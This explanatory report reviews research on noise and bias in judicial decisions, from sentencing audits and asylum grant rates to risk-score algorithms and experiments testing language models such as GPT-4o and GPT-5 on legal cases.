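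The decline before lunch contributes less to occasion noise than it may appear from the table, because noise is measured as a standard deviation and most cases fall between the best and the worst moment. If the chance of release falls steadily by 6 percentage points during a session and the cases are evenly spaced, the standard deviation is 6 divided by the square root of 12, or about 1.7 points. In the same court, the judges' release rates for cases with identical recorded facts had a standard deviation of almost 10 points. Components of noise add as squares, so the decline contributes about 3 units of variance and the differences between judges contribute almost 100.

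The asylum judges' reaction to the previous case also gives a standard deviation of at most about 1.7 points, even using the 3.3-point estimate. Ramadan has a larger effect, but only on Muslim judges, for whom a 20-point rise in one month out of twelve gives a standard deviation of about 5.5 points.

These figures are a lower limit on occasion noise, because each study measures the average effect of one observable cause. If one judge became 10 points harsher when tired and another 10 points more lenient, the average would not change although both were noisy. Shroff and Vamvourellis looked separately at the nine judges with the most cases. For most of them, the release rate was either nearly flat or too uncertain to show a trend, so large opposite effects are not obvious, but smaller ones could exist. Court records also do not show whether a judge slept badly or had a quarrel at breakfast.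 Together, such causes could affect decisions more than lunch and the weather do, and a study that averages over many judges would miss them.

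## How far judges disagree on the same case

To compare judges directly, researchers have to give them identical files. US federal judges organised one of the first large noise audits, reported in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974). Fifty trial judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont received five presentence reports a week for six weeks, each a probation officer's account of the crime and the offender. The first 20 were real reports with the names changed, chosen to represent the courts' ordinary work.

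The judges disagreed widely in most of these 20 cases. The table gives the prison terms in five of them, leaving out the fines and probation that judges often added. Sentences from 39 to 49 judges were counted in each case, so the sixth sentence from either end of the range marks off roughly the top or bottom eighth.

| Crime | Most severe | Sixth most severe | Median | Sixth least severe | Least severe |
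|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years | none |
| Tax offence | 3 years | 3 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | 6 months | none | none | none |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges did not all agree on whether the offender should go to prison. In 12 cases, this disagreement remained when Partridge and Eldridge compared only the sixth harshest sentence with the sixth most lenient.

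Parole would have narrowed some of the differences in prison time. In the extortion case, the offender could have applied for parole after one year under the mildest sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest. But parole would not have removed the difference between going to prison under one judge and getting probation from another.

Experience did not reduce disagreement among the judges. The 32 who had joined the bench by August 1968 disagreed with one another about as much as the 18 who had joined since July 1971. Differences between districts were small compared with those between judges in the same district.

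### Few judges were always harsh

Partridge and Eldridge also ranked the judges from most to least severe in each of 13 cases. Of the 50 judges, 29 had an average rank within three places of the middle, and 26 of those were among the ten harshest in at least one case and the ten mildest in another. One judge gave the mildest sentence in one case and the second harshest in another. Only three judges were consistently severe or lenient, so the disagreement did not come mainly from level noise, which would have put the same judges near the top every time.

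General severity accounts for at most about a sixth of the spread in ranks, since the judges' average ranks have a variance of about 36 and the ranks from 1 to 50 have a variance of about 208. The true share is probably smaller, because averages over only 13 cases would differ somewhat by chance. The rest is pattern noise, including any occasion noise. This estimate is rough, because a step from two to three years of probation counts as much in the ranks as one from five to ten years in prison.

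### The 1981 study behind *Noise*

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein take their main legal example from *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), an audit that measured sentences in years. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges across the country in the autumn of 1979, and the main analysis covers 208 of them. Each judge sentenced the offenders in 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud. A card for each case gave seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. The judges had to state the time the offender should actually serve, so parole would not shrink the differences between their sentences.

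The judges were unanimous on whether to imprison the offender in only 3 of the 16 cases, according to UChicago News. In one case, the average sentence was 8.5 years and the longest was life. *Noise* gives an average sentence of 7.0 years and a standard deviation of 3.4 years within a typical case, so two randomly chosen judges would differ by about 3.8 years, on average, on the same offender.

The book puts level noise at 2.4 years. Because the squares of level noise and pattern noise add up to the square of the total noise, pattern noise is the square root of 3.4² − 2.4², or about 2.4 years. The book concludes that the two contribute about equally.

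Clancy and colleagues' own figures give pattern noise a larger share. They divided the variation in each part of the sentence into three sources:

| Part of the sentence | Facts of the case | Judge's general severity | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

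The interactions arise mostly because judges respond differently to the same facts, which is pattern noise. They account for 34% of the variation in prison terms, while differences in judges' general severity, or level noise, account for 21%. Dividing the published sums of squares by the 3,328 sentences gives about 2.7 years of level noise, 3.4 years of pattern noise and 4.3 years of system noise, which combines the two. The book's total may be lower because it describes the typical case, while this calculation gives more weight to the cases with the widest disagreement.

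The first row of the table concerns a yes-or-no decision, like the Israeli boards' parole rulings, but its 53% exaggerates pattern noise. Suppose that all judges rank the offenders in the same order and differ only in their threshold for prison. They will all imprison the worst offender and spare the mildest, so the stricter judges will stand out only in the middling cases. This appears in the statistics as an interaction between judge and case, even though the judges differ only in severity.

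### Settled views and passing moods

Much of the level noise in the 1981 study seems to reflect judges' lasting opinions. In a subsample of 116 judges, attitudes and region explained about 40% of the variation in average prison terms. Judges who cared most about keeping offenders off the streets gave longer terms, as did conservatives and judges from the South.

Some of the pattern noise looks equally stable. Judges disagreed most about how much worse bank robbery is than fraud, which accounted for 11.7 of the 34 percentage points of interaction. Disagreement over how much a criminal record should count added 4.8. If the interactions had been random, each characteristic would have accounted for a little over 2 points. The other four characteristics, including age and role in the crime, were at or below that level.

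The study could not measure occasion noise, because each judge saw each case once. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that their figures probably understate the full disparity. *Noise* treats any occasion noise in the study as part of pattern noise, but some of it may be in the level noise. Each judge sentenced all 16 offenders in one interview, so a judge in a bad mood that day could have been harsher in every case and looked generally severe.

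Most evidence on how consistently people judge the same thing twice comes from fields other than law. *Noise* describes a major American wine competition where experts unknowingly tasted the same wines twice and gave only 18% of them the same score both times. This result shows that experts can be inconsistent, but it doesn't measure how often judges are.

### Money, premiums and the choice of scale

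The share of variation that is noise also depends on the scale people use. In an experiment on punitive damages, money that a court awards to punish a company, mock jurors each considered ten cases in which a product had harmed someone. Noise made up 51% of the variation in their answers when they used a labelled scale to rate how severely to punish the company, and 94% when they named a sum in dollars.

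The jurors mostly agreed on which companies deserved more punishment, but not on how many dollars that meant. A juror who started with a high award gave high awards throughout. Replacing each juror's awards with their ranks removed these differences in level and reduced noise to 49%. Judges have more guidance, because the law sets maximum sentences, but they too may agree on how serious a crime is and still give different prison terms.

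People with a strong financial reason to be accurate also disagree. An insurance premium that is too high or too low costs the company money. In an audit at one insurer, underwriters independently set premiums for the same customers. *Noise* reports that the typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average premium, whereas executives had expected about 10%. The 3.8-year difference between federal judges is 54% of their average sentence, so on this rough comparison the two professions are equally noisy. Rival philosophies of punishment could explain some of the disagreement among judges, but not among underwriters.

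### A Polish exam as a noise audit

When an audit uses short invented cases, researchers could mistake carelessness for a real difference of opinion, because a busy judge who reads a few lines about an imaginary thief may not think hard. The criminologist Andrzej Uhl calls answers to such cases "cheap talk" in an article by the Cambridge Institute of Criminology.

Uhl and Pickett (2026), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, avoided this problem by studying the judicial exam that early-career candidates for the bench take in Poland. In one part of the exam, 232 candidates had 390 minutes to read the same court file of over 100 pages, write a judgment with a sentence, and justify it at length. Their career prospects depended on the result, and none knew what the others had decided. They were at a similar stage of their careers, so differences in experience could not explain much of the spread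 in their decisions.

They still disagreed about what kind of punishment the offender should receive:

| Sentence | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Suspended prison term | 54% |
| Community service | 30% |
| Immediate prison term | 9% |
| Fine | 5% |

On these figures, two randomly chosen candidates would pick different kinds of punishment about 61% of the time. They would disagree on whether to send the offender straight to prison only about 16% of the time, because 91% of candidates did not do so.

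Candidates who chose the same kind of punishment often differed on the amount. Prison terms ranged from a few months to several years, and the largest fines were many times the smallest. In a theft case, some candidates ended the proceedings or imposed a fine worth about six Big Macs, while others imposed four months in prison or 300 hours of community service. In a burglary case, some candidates chose probation and others a year in prison.

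This is better evidence than the American vignettes that disagreement persists when people read a case carefully. It is weaker evidence about the kind of disagreement, because each candidate passed only one sentence, and a harsh one could reflect general severity, a dislike of this particular thief, or a bad day.

Exam candidates are also an imperfect substitute for sitting judges. They have not spent years seeing what colleagues do and which sentences a higher court overturns, so their decisions may vary more. But they also want to please the examiners, which could push them towards safe, conventional answers. The American judges of 1974 did not converge with experience, which suggests that Polish candidates might not either, but the two legal systems are very different. The stakes also differed from those in court, since a bad judgment could harm the candidate's career but no defendant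 would serve the sentence.

### Asylum cases assigned by lot

Studies of real cases avoid the problem of imaginary defendants, and random assignment makes the judges comparable. The best-known example is *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag of American asylum decisions. Among applicants from Colombia, one Miami judge granted 5% of applications and another in the same building granted 88%, so differences in nationality cannot explain the gap.

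Chen (2018), in *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, approached the same courts by asking how early a computer could predict the outcome. The records covered about half a million decisions by 441 judges, going back to 1981. A statistical model learned from earlier cases and then predicted later ones:

| What the model knew | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Judge | 71% |
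| Judge and date the case opened | 73% |
| Judge and nationality | 76% |
| Judge, nationality and opening date | 78% |
| Everything recorded by the end of the case | 82% |

The model was right 78% of the time before the judge had heard any evidence, and everything that happened afterwards raised its accuracy by only 4 points. But judges granted only about 35% of applications, so predicting a refusal every time would be right about 65% of the time. Knowing which judge has the case improves on that by 6 points.

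The judge appears more important on a second measure. Given one successful and one unsuccessful application, a model that uses only the judge's identity scores the successful one higher 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 88% for the full model.

Chen suggests that early predictability may be a sign of snap judgments. That is plausible for judges who grant or refuse nearly everything, who were the easiest to predict. It is less convincing for the model as a whole, because applicants' nationality and the date can matter for good reasons, such as a war in their home country. Judges with middling grant rates also held more hearings per case than those who rarely granted asylum, so they were probably not deciding at random.

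Grant rates, like other comparisons based on random assignment, mainly reveal level noise, because two judges with the same rate may favour entirely different applicants. Comparing their rates for each nationality would show part of this pattern noise, but not a judge's reaction to something that nobody recorded. Grant rates also hide occasion noise, since a judge who is strict on some days and lenient on others can have the same yearly rate as a consistent one.

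Appeal courts offer a partial solution, because several judges vote on the same case. The BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes a study by Henrik Sigstad of more than 2,900 such cases in five settings, including the US Supreme Court and the Norwegian Court of Appeals. Researchers who use random assignment to measure the effects of punishment usually assume that a stricter judge is stricter in every case, and Sigstad examined whether they can safely rely on this assumption. The school calls the result a "green light" for this kind of research. The result supports the averages such research estimates, but judges may still disagree often over individual cases. Judges on a panel can also discuss the case before they vote, which may conceal some of their disagreement.

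### Guidelines, first mandatory and then advisory

In 1984 Congress responded to the complaints about disparity by creating the United States Sentencing Commission. Its guidelines, which took effect in 1987, set a range of months for each combination of offence and criminal record, and judges had to stay within it unless they could justify a departure. The Commission based the ranges largely on average past sentences, so it could reduce noise without deciding what the right sentence was, but any bias in those averages could carry over into the guidelines.

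The guidelines seem to have modestly reduced differences between judges. *Noise* cites a study by James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith, who compared judges' average sentences in real cases. The expected difference between two judges was 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986 and 1987. It fell to 11%, or 3.9 months, between 1988 and 1993. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) also found a modest reduction, but noted that experts still disagreed on whether the guidelines had worked.

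In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. The legal scholar Crystal Yang studied almost 400,000 defendants before and after the ruling and found that differences between judges roughly doubled. While the guidelines were mandatory, a relatively harsh judge gave sentences 2.8 months longer than an average judge. The 3.9 months is the gap between any two judges, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

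Yang's results suggest that prosecutors also contribute to the variation, because they seemed to choose charges with mandatory minimum sentences partly according to which judge had the case. A rule that binds only judges can therefore leave some of the variation in place or shift it to other officials.

TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects government records, examined more than 370,000 federal cases from 2007 to 2011 and found that typical sentences still differed between judges in the same courthouse. It warns that estimates of disparity depend heavily on the method. Judges became more alike when the rules were binding and less alike when they became advisory, though the size of these changes is less certain than their direction. These studies compare averages, so they show how level noise changed but provide little evidence about pattern noise.

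### Whether the audits exaggerate

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein suspect in *Noise* that judges disagree even more in real courts than they did in the 1981 study. The study's invented cases were easy to compare because the judges saw them one after another, and a real trial gives judges many more details to disagree about. Clancy and colleagues thought it unlikely that more information would bring judges together, because earlier research had found that people who decide on sentences and parole rely on only about five factors.

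Partridge and Eldridge worried more that the lack of real consequences might exaggerate the disagreement. Harsh judges might be even harsher when no family would suffer, and lenient judges even more lenient when no released offender could find another victim. To test this, they looked only at how the more experienced judges sentenced eight familiar types of crime, since habit should have guided those judges even in an exercise. The disagreement was about as wide as before. They concluded that the experiment reasonably approximated the courtroom, except in one district where judges consulted two colleagues before passing sentence.

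Results from real cases suggest that the 1981 audit overstates level noise. With level noise of 2.4 years, the average sentences of two randomly chosen judges would differ by about 2.7 years, or 39% of the overall average. Anderson, Kling and Stith found a difference of 17% in real cases just before the guidelines, less than half as much. Part of the gap arises because the audit compared judges from all over the country, including the harsher South, whereas studies of random assignment compare judges within a court. Plea bargains, probation officers' recommendations and local custom may also make real sentences more alike.

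There is no similar check on pattern noise, because real defendants are not sentenced twice. Disagreement persisted in the Polish exam despite a thick file and a strong incentive, but the exam does not show whether these reduce it. To find out, a court would need several of its judges to write full judgments on the same real files, then judge some of those files again months later.

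## Statistical risk scores compared with judges

The error equation implies that removing noise makes decisions more accurate only if bias does not grow. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s by comparing experts with formulas, including formulas that copy the experts' judgments.

### Copying an expert

In judgmental bootstrapping, a researcher collects an expert's past judgments and works out how much weight the expert gave to each fact. A formula with those weights then replaces the expert. The researcher fits the formula to the expert's judgments, so they don't need to know what happened afterwards.

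Suppose a judge rates prisoners' risk of reoffending and adds 2 points, on average, for each earlier prison term. The judge also rates everyone 3 points higher on bad mornings and 3 points lower on good ones. If the judge's mood is unrelated to which prisoners appear, its effect averages out over several hundred ratings, and a formula fitted to those ratings keeps only the 2 points per prison term. The formula has no occasion noise, but it keeps the judge's mistakes. If a prison term should add only 1 point, the formula adds 1 point too many for every term.

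The copy also loses any of the judge's skills that don't fit a simple formula, such as noticing that two facts matter only in combination. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) worked out when the gain in consistency outweighs this loss. He listed boredom, fatigue and illness among the causes of experts' inconsistency, four decades before the Israeli parole study.

Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. They saw only the patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. All the patients already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so he could measure accuracy as the correlation between ratings and diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two accuracies are:

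copy's accuracy = *G* × *Rₑ*

expert's accuracy = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

*Rₑ* is how well the best formula of this kind predicts the diagnosis, and *G* is how closely the expert's formula agrees with that best formula. *Rₛ* is how well the expert's formula predicts the expert's ratings. *C* measures whether its errors in predicting the ratings are related to the best formula's errors in predicting the diagnoses.

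For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68 and *Rₑ* was 0.46, so the copy's accuracy was their product, 0.31. Multiplying that by *Rₛ*, which was 0.77, reduces the expert's accuracy to 0.24. The second term, the expert's insight beyond the formula, adds back about 0.05. The psychologists' average accuracy was 0.28, slightly below the copy's.

Of the 29 copies, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they came from. Even when a copy learned from a tenth of the judgments and competed on the other patients, it won 72% of the comparisons. But the gains were small, and other methods did better:

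| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Copy of the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

Copying one psychologist closes only about a sixth of the gap between 0.28 and 0.46. Averaging all 29 closes more of it, reaching 0.35, because it removes the weights peculiar to each psychologist as well as passing lapses. A copy of that average did no better than the average itself. The remaining gap probably comes mostly from mistakes that the psychologists shared, which greater consistency would not correct. A court could also reduce noise without a machine by averaging the decisions of several judges, although this would be inefficient, as Goldberg says of having every clinician judge every case.

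The expert's wisdom may explain little of the copy's success. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reported that formulas with random weights also beat human judges, provided each fact counted in the right direction. In that case, much of the benefit comes from adding up relevant facts the same way each time, and the exact weights matter less. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, also by Dawes, made the same case for other rough formulas, including ones with weights chosen by intuition.

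### Statistical and clinical prediction

Most research compares experts with formulas fitted to real outcomes. The psychologist William Grove and four colleagues pooled 136 such studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. In many studies the two were about equally accurate, so using a formula does not always improve predictions.

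The average is also a poor guide to how well any particular product performs. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS uses more than 130 variables but predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. This comparison may overstate how well people predict in practice, though. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, notes that human predictions in experiments can be very different from those of real judges, who have to work from police reports, victim statements and other untidy material.

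### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known comparison with real judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of the bail algorithm that Sunstein describes. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained and tested the algorithm on 758,027 decisions from New York City. Their main measure of "crime" is failure to appear in court.

All research comparing risk scores with judges faces the same problem. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done outside. If an algorithm would have released that person, the records cannot show whether it would have been right.

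Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who saw similar defendants because cases were assigned almost at random. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is on record, and use the algorithm to select the 10 with the highest predicted risk for jail. This leaves 80 released defendants, the same number as the strict judge released. If fewer of them miss court than among the strict judge's 80, the algorithm made better choices than the strict judge about whom to jail.

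The algorithm was better than judges at choosing whom to jail. *Man and machine* explains that strict judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than mainly the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released.

The study's two main figures come from simulations in which the algorithm makes every decision. Crime would fall by up to 24.7% if the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges did, or the number of people jailed would fall by up to 41.9% if crime stayed at the same level. A city could not have both reductions in full. The gains are possible because judges released some very risky defendants. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that jailing one of them would let a court release several low-risk people without any more missed court dates.

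The simulations are weaker evidence than the comparison of lenient and strict judges, because they include people whom every judge might have jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. If judges jailed them for a good reason that the records omit, the simulated results are too optimistic.

### How much of the gain comes from consistency

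An algorithm can beat judges by being more consistent or by weighing the facts better. Some of the improvement in New York clearly comes from better weights, since judges overweighted the current charge. To help separate these two effects, Kleinberg and colleagues also used bootstrapping, which meant training a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This model also reduced crime more than the judges did.

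Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that inconsistency harmed the judges' decisions more than information outside the records improved them. They argue that whatever else influenced the judges, such as mood or the defendant's appearance, added noise on balance, even though seeing the defendant and hearing the lawyers should give a judge an advantage over a model that has only the file. This is good evidence that noise made the decisions worse, but weaker evidence about hunger or fatigue, because a model trained on many judges' decisions also averages out lasting differences between the judges.

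Judges might also have aims other than the one the algorithm pursues. A judge who releases a risky defendant may know the risk but want to spare a parent from jail. Using the same New York data, the economist Ashesh Rambachan tested whether any set of aims could justify a judge's decisions if the judge's predictions were accurate. No set of aims could do so for at least 20% of judges, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The share of judges who predict poorly could be higher, because some set of aims might justify a judge's decisions even if the judge's predictions were inaccurate.

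### When judges see the score and keep the decision

Courts rarely let a formula make the decision. In Virginia, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet that adds up points for age, criminal record, employment and similar facts. Since 2002, a ticked box on the cover sheet has recommended an alternative to prison or jail, or a shorter term, for nonviolent offenders with low scores. The state wanted to divert the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders.

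Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the risk score cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were nearly identical, except that only one was recommended for diversion. Offenders with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore paid attention to the score, but they diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for it. The overall share of nonviolent offenders behind bars did not change, and the study found no robust fall in reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

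Much of the departure from the formula reflected leniency toward young offenders rather than noise. Young people scored high because they reoffend more, but judges tend to consider them less blameworthy. If judges had followed every recommendation, the gap in incarceration between younger and older offenders would have widened by 15 percentage points instead of the actual 4. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the formula strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the judges were wrong depends on the purpose of sentencing, which a prediction of reoffending cannot settle.

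Elsewhere, risk scores have changed judges' decisions even less. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignore the state's sentencing tool. In a randomised trial, some bail judges saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used risk score, and others did not. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on decisions. The figures in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) imply that judges without the score disagreed with what it would have recommended in about 30% of cases, and that judges who saw it still often disagreed with it.

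Bail is a better setting for evaluating these overrides because the law gives judges a narrower task. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges may consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look inaccurate.

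On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by overriding it in randomly chosen cases. The roughly 10% who beat the algorithm had about as much experience as the other judges but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues also built a statistical model of each group of judges from the facts in the file. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had. The better judges did better than theirs, so they must have noticed something useful outside the file. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic facts such as race.

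Some of the weaker judges' errors look like occasion noise. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. Letting judges override a score can therefore bring back the noise that the score was meant to remove, but forbidding all overrides would lose the contribution of the best judges.

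Researchers usually cannot see everything that influenced a judge's decision. They could see more of it in a newer Utah trial, described in *Triage Score* (2026), because judges there make the first release decision from written files, without a hearing. How the defendant looked or spoke in court therefore cannot explain an override. The researchers obtained the police affidavits and other material that the judges saw, and randomised whether the PSA was included.

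### The variation a fixed formula hides

A formula gives identical files the same score, but that score depends on how the formula was designed. Virginia's designers based theirs on a random sample of 1,500 offenders. A different sample of that size would have produced slightly different points for age or past convictions, putting some people near the cutoff on the other side of it. Later adjustments have the same effect. In July 2004 the state raised the cutoff by three points, so an offender who had just missed a recommendation for diversion in June would have received one a month later.

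Even when everyone uses the same data, there is still a choice of formula, because equally accurate formulas can disagree about individuals. This is called model multiplicity. When two yes-or-no formulas disagree about a person, exactly one of them is wrong. Two formulas that are each wrong about 30% of people could therefore disagree about anywhere from 0% to 60% of people, depending on how much their errors overlap.

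*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) compared a baseline model's predictions on eight datasets with those of every competing model whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. On arrest data from the debate over COMPAS, 44% of people received a different prediction from at least one competitor. That figure combines many competitors. Replacing the baseline with the single competitor that disagreed with it most would change 17% of the predictions.

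In a related dataset on violent crime, 72.9% of African-Americans had conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people. For many of these defendants, the prediction depended on a technical choice they could not see or challenge.

More recent work suggests that models typically disagree less than this. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that models with similar accuracy agreed about prison inmates much more often than the theoretical minimum. This is compatible with the 2019 figures, which come from searching for the competing models that disagree most. Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the good models produces. Nobody would then be rated high-risk because of an unlucky choice of model, but scores would fall overall, biasing the assessments towards leniency.

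How much an arbitrary score affects a person also depends on who makes the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a direct test of this in college admissions, in which a reviewer sees one of two equally defensible scores for the same application. Virginia offers a rough indication for courts. If another formula had moved an offender across the cutoff there, the chance of being locked up would have changed by about 6 percentage points, whereas the outcome would have reversed if the formula had made the decision itself. Judges' discretion adds noise, but it also reduces the effect of an arbitrary formula.

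### Bias in every case

Judges are biased too. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) attribute two-thirds of the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to judges' decisions rather than to differences in the defendants' risk. In the simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could reduce racial disparities and crime at the same time.

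That result depends on the data and on how the designers use them. Stevenson and Doleac warn that a criminal record may reflect unequal policing and prosecution as much as actual crime. If police arrest people in one neighbourhood more readily, a formula that counts arrests will overstate the risk of its residents. Judges might make the same mistake to different degrees, and some might discount such arrests, but a single formula gives every defendant from that neighbourhood an inflated score.

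A formula can also be too harsh in general. When the PSA and the judges in the randomised trial disagreed, the PSA usually recommended the harsher option. The early analysis of that trial suggests that the PSA's recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a community considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful. If they are too severe, a court that always followed them would have no occasion noise but would consistently demand cash bail from the same kinds of low-risk people.

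## Whether language models react to sympathy, emotion and workload

A hardship story cannot change a risk score, because nobody enters the story into the formula. A language model reads the whole file, including the defendant's regrets and the victim's injuries. It has no body, but it learned from text written by people who respond to such things, so a moving story could still change its decision. It doesn't work long days, but its workload can still be heavy, because a user can give it dozens of cases or rules at once.

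### A war-crimes appeal

Holger Spamann, who rechecked the study of temperature and asylum, ran an experiment with his colleague Klöhn in which 31 American federal judges decided an appeal by a senior officer. A tribunal had convicted him of helping another army commit war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that his help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some judges received an earlier decision that supported the conviction, and others received one that pointed towards reversing it. In some versions the officer regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while in others he ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The experimenters regarded his character as legally irrelevant, so a difference in the judges' decisions between these versions would measure the effect of sympathy.

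Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 times in each of the four versions. They compared its 100 decisions with those of the judges and of 91 law students. Their published comparisons imply that these shares upheld the conviction:

| Earlier decision | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
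| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Points to reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Points to reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Overall, the judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic officer. GPT-4o was 6 points less likely to do so, which could easily be chance. With 100 runs, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the experiment rules out a reaction as strong as the judges' but not a small one.

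The evidence on human judges is weaker than the headline suggests, because nearly all of their reaction to sympathy comes from the first two rows, which cover only about 17 judges. In the other two rows, the judges there treated the two officers almost alike.

GPT-4o ignored the defendant's character, but its decisions were still biased and noisy. It upheld 76% of the convictions when the earlier decision pointed to reversal. Posner and Saran suggest this may be because appeal courts usually uphold convictions in the texts it learned from. When they repeated the experiment with settings meant to reproduce the first results, 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

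Some newer models did react to sympathy. Posner and Saran tested four that could read the complete file, whereas GPT-4o had read the trial judgment and the earlier decision only in summary. They ran each model at two levels of randomness. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic officer at both levels and GPT-4.1 at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic officer at one level, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect.

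Posner and Saran think the summaries may have removed the subtle signs of sympathy from GPT-4o's material. That is doubtful, because they say those signs appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. The models may instead differ from one another.

### A car accident and a limit on damages

Judges rarely hear war-crimes appeals, so in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used an ordinary dispute that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman had been severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain and suffering and other non-financial losses at $750,000. The judges had to decide whether Nebraska or Kansas law applied. Kansas limited damages for pain and suffering to $250,000.

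The correct choice depended on where the court sat. A Wyoming court had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

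GPT-5 chose the correct law in all 200 of its runs. The judges did so 52% of the time. Other models varied widely:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Human judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on any of the models or on the judges, so this experiment doesn't show that sympathy influences judges but not language models.

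The judges may also have been less erratic than their score suggests. Under Wyoming's plain rule, 10 of 13 judges followed the law, compared with 22 of 48 under South Dakota's vaguer test. Posner and Saran are not sure that the vaguer test has only one correct answer. Some judges may have used its flexibility to avoid the limit on damages. Only 31% of the judges chose Kansas law, although it was the correct choice for 46%. GPT-4o and both Llama models also tended to avoid the limit. Every version described the woman's injuries in gruesome terms, so the experiment cannot show whether the injuries influenced anyone.

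GPT-4.1 scored 50%, almost the same as the judges, but without their inconsistency. It was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, apparently because it always chose the state where the friends lived.

Posner and Saran accept that 200 runs of one model are not a sample of 200 judges. The runs are more like repeated answers from one person, and they show only how much chance affects that model. The 61 judges also differed from one another in experience and outlook. Disagreement between models is more comparable to disagreement between judges, and here it was large.

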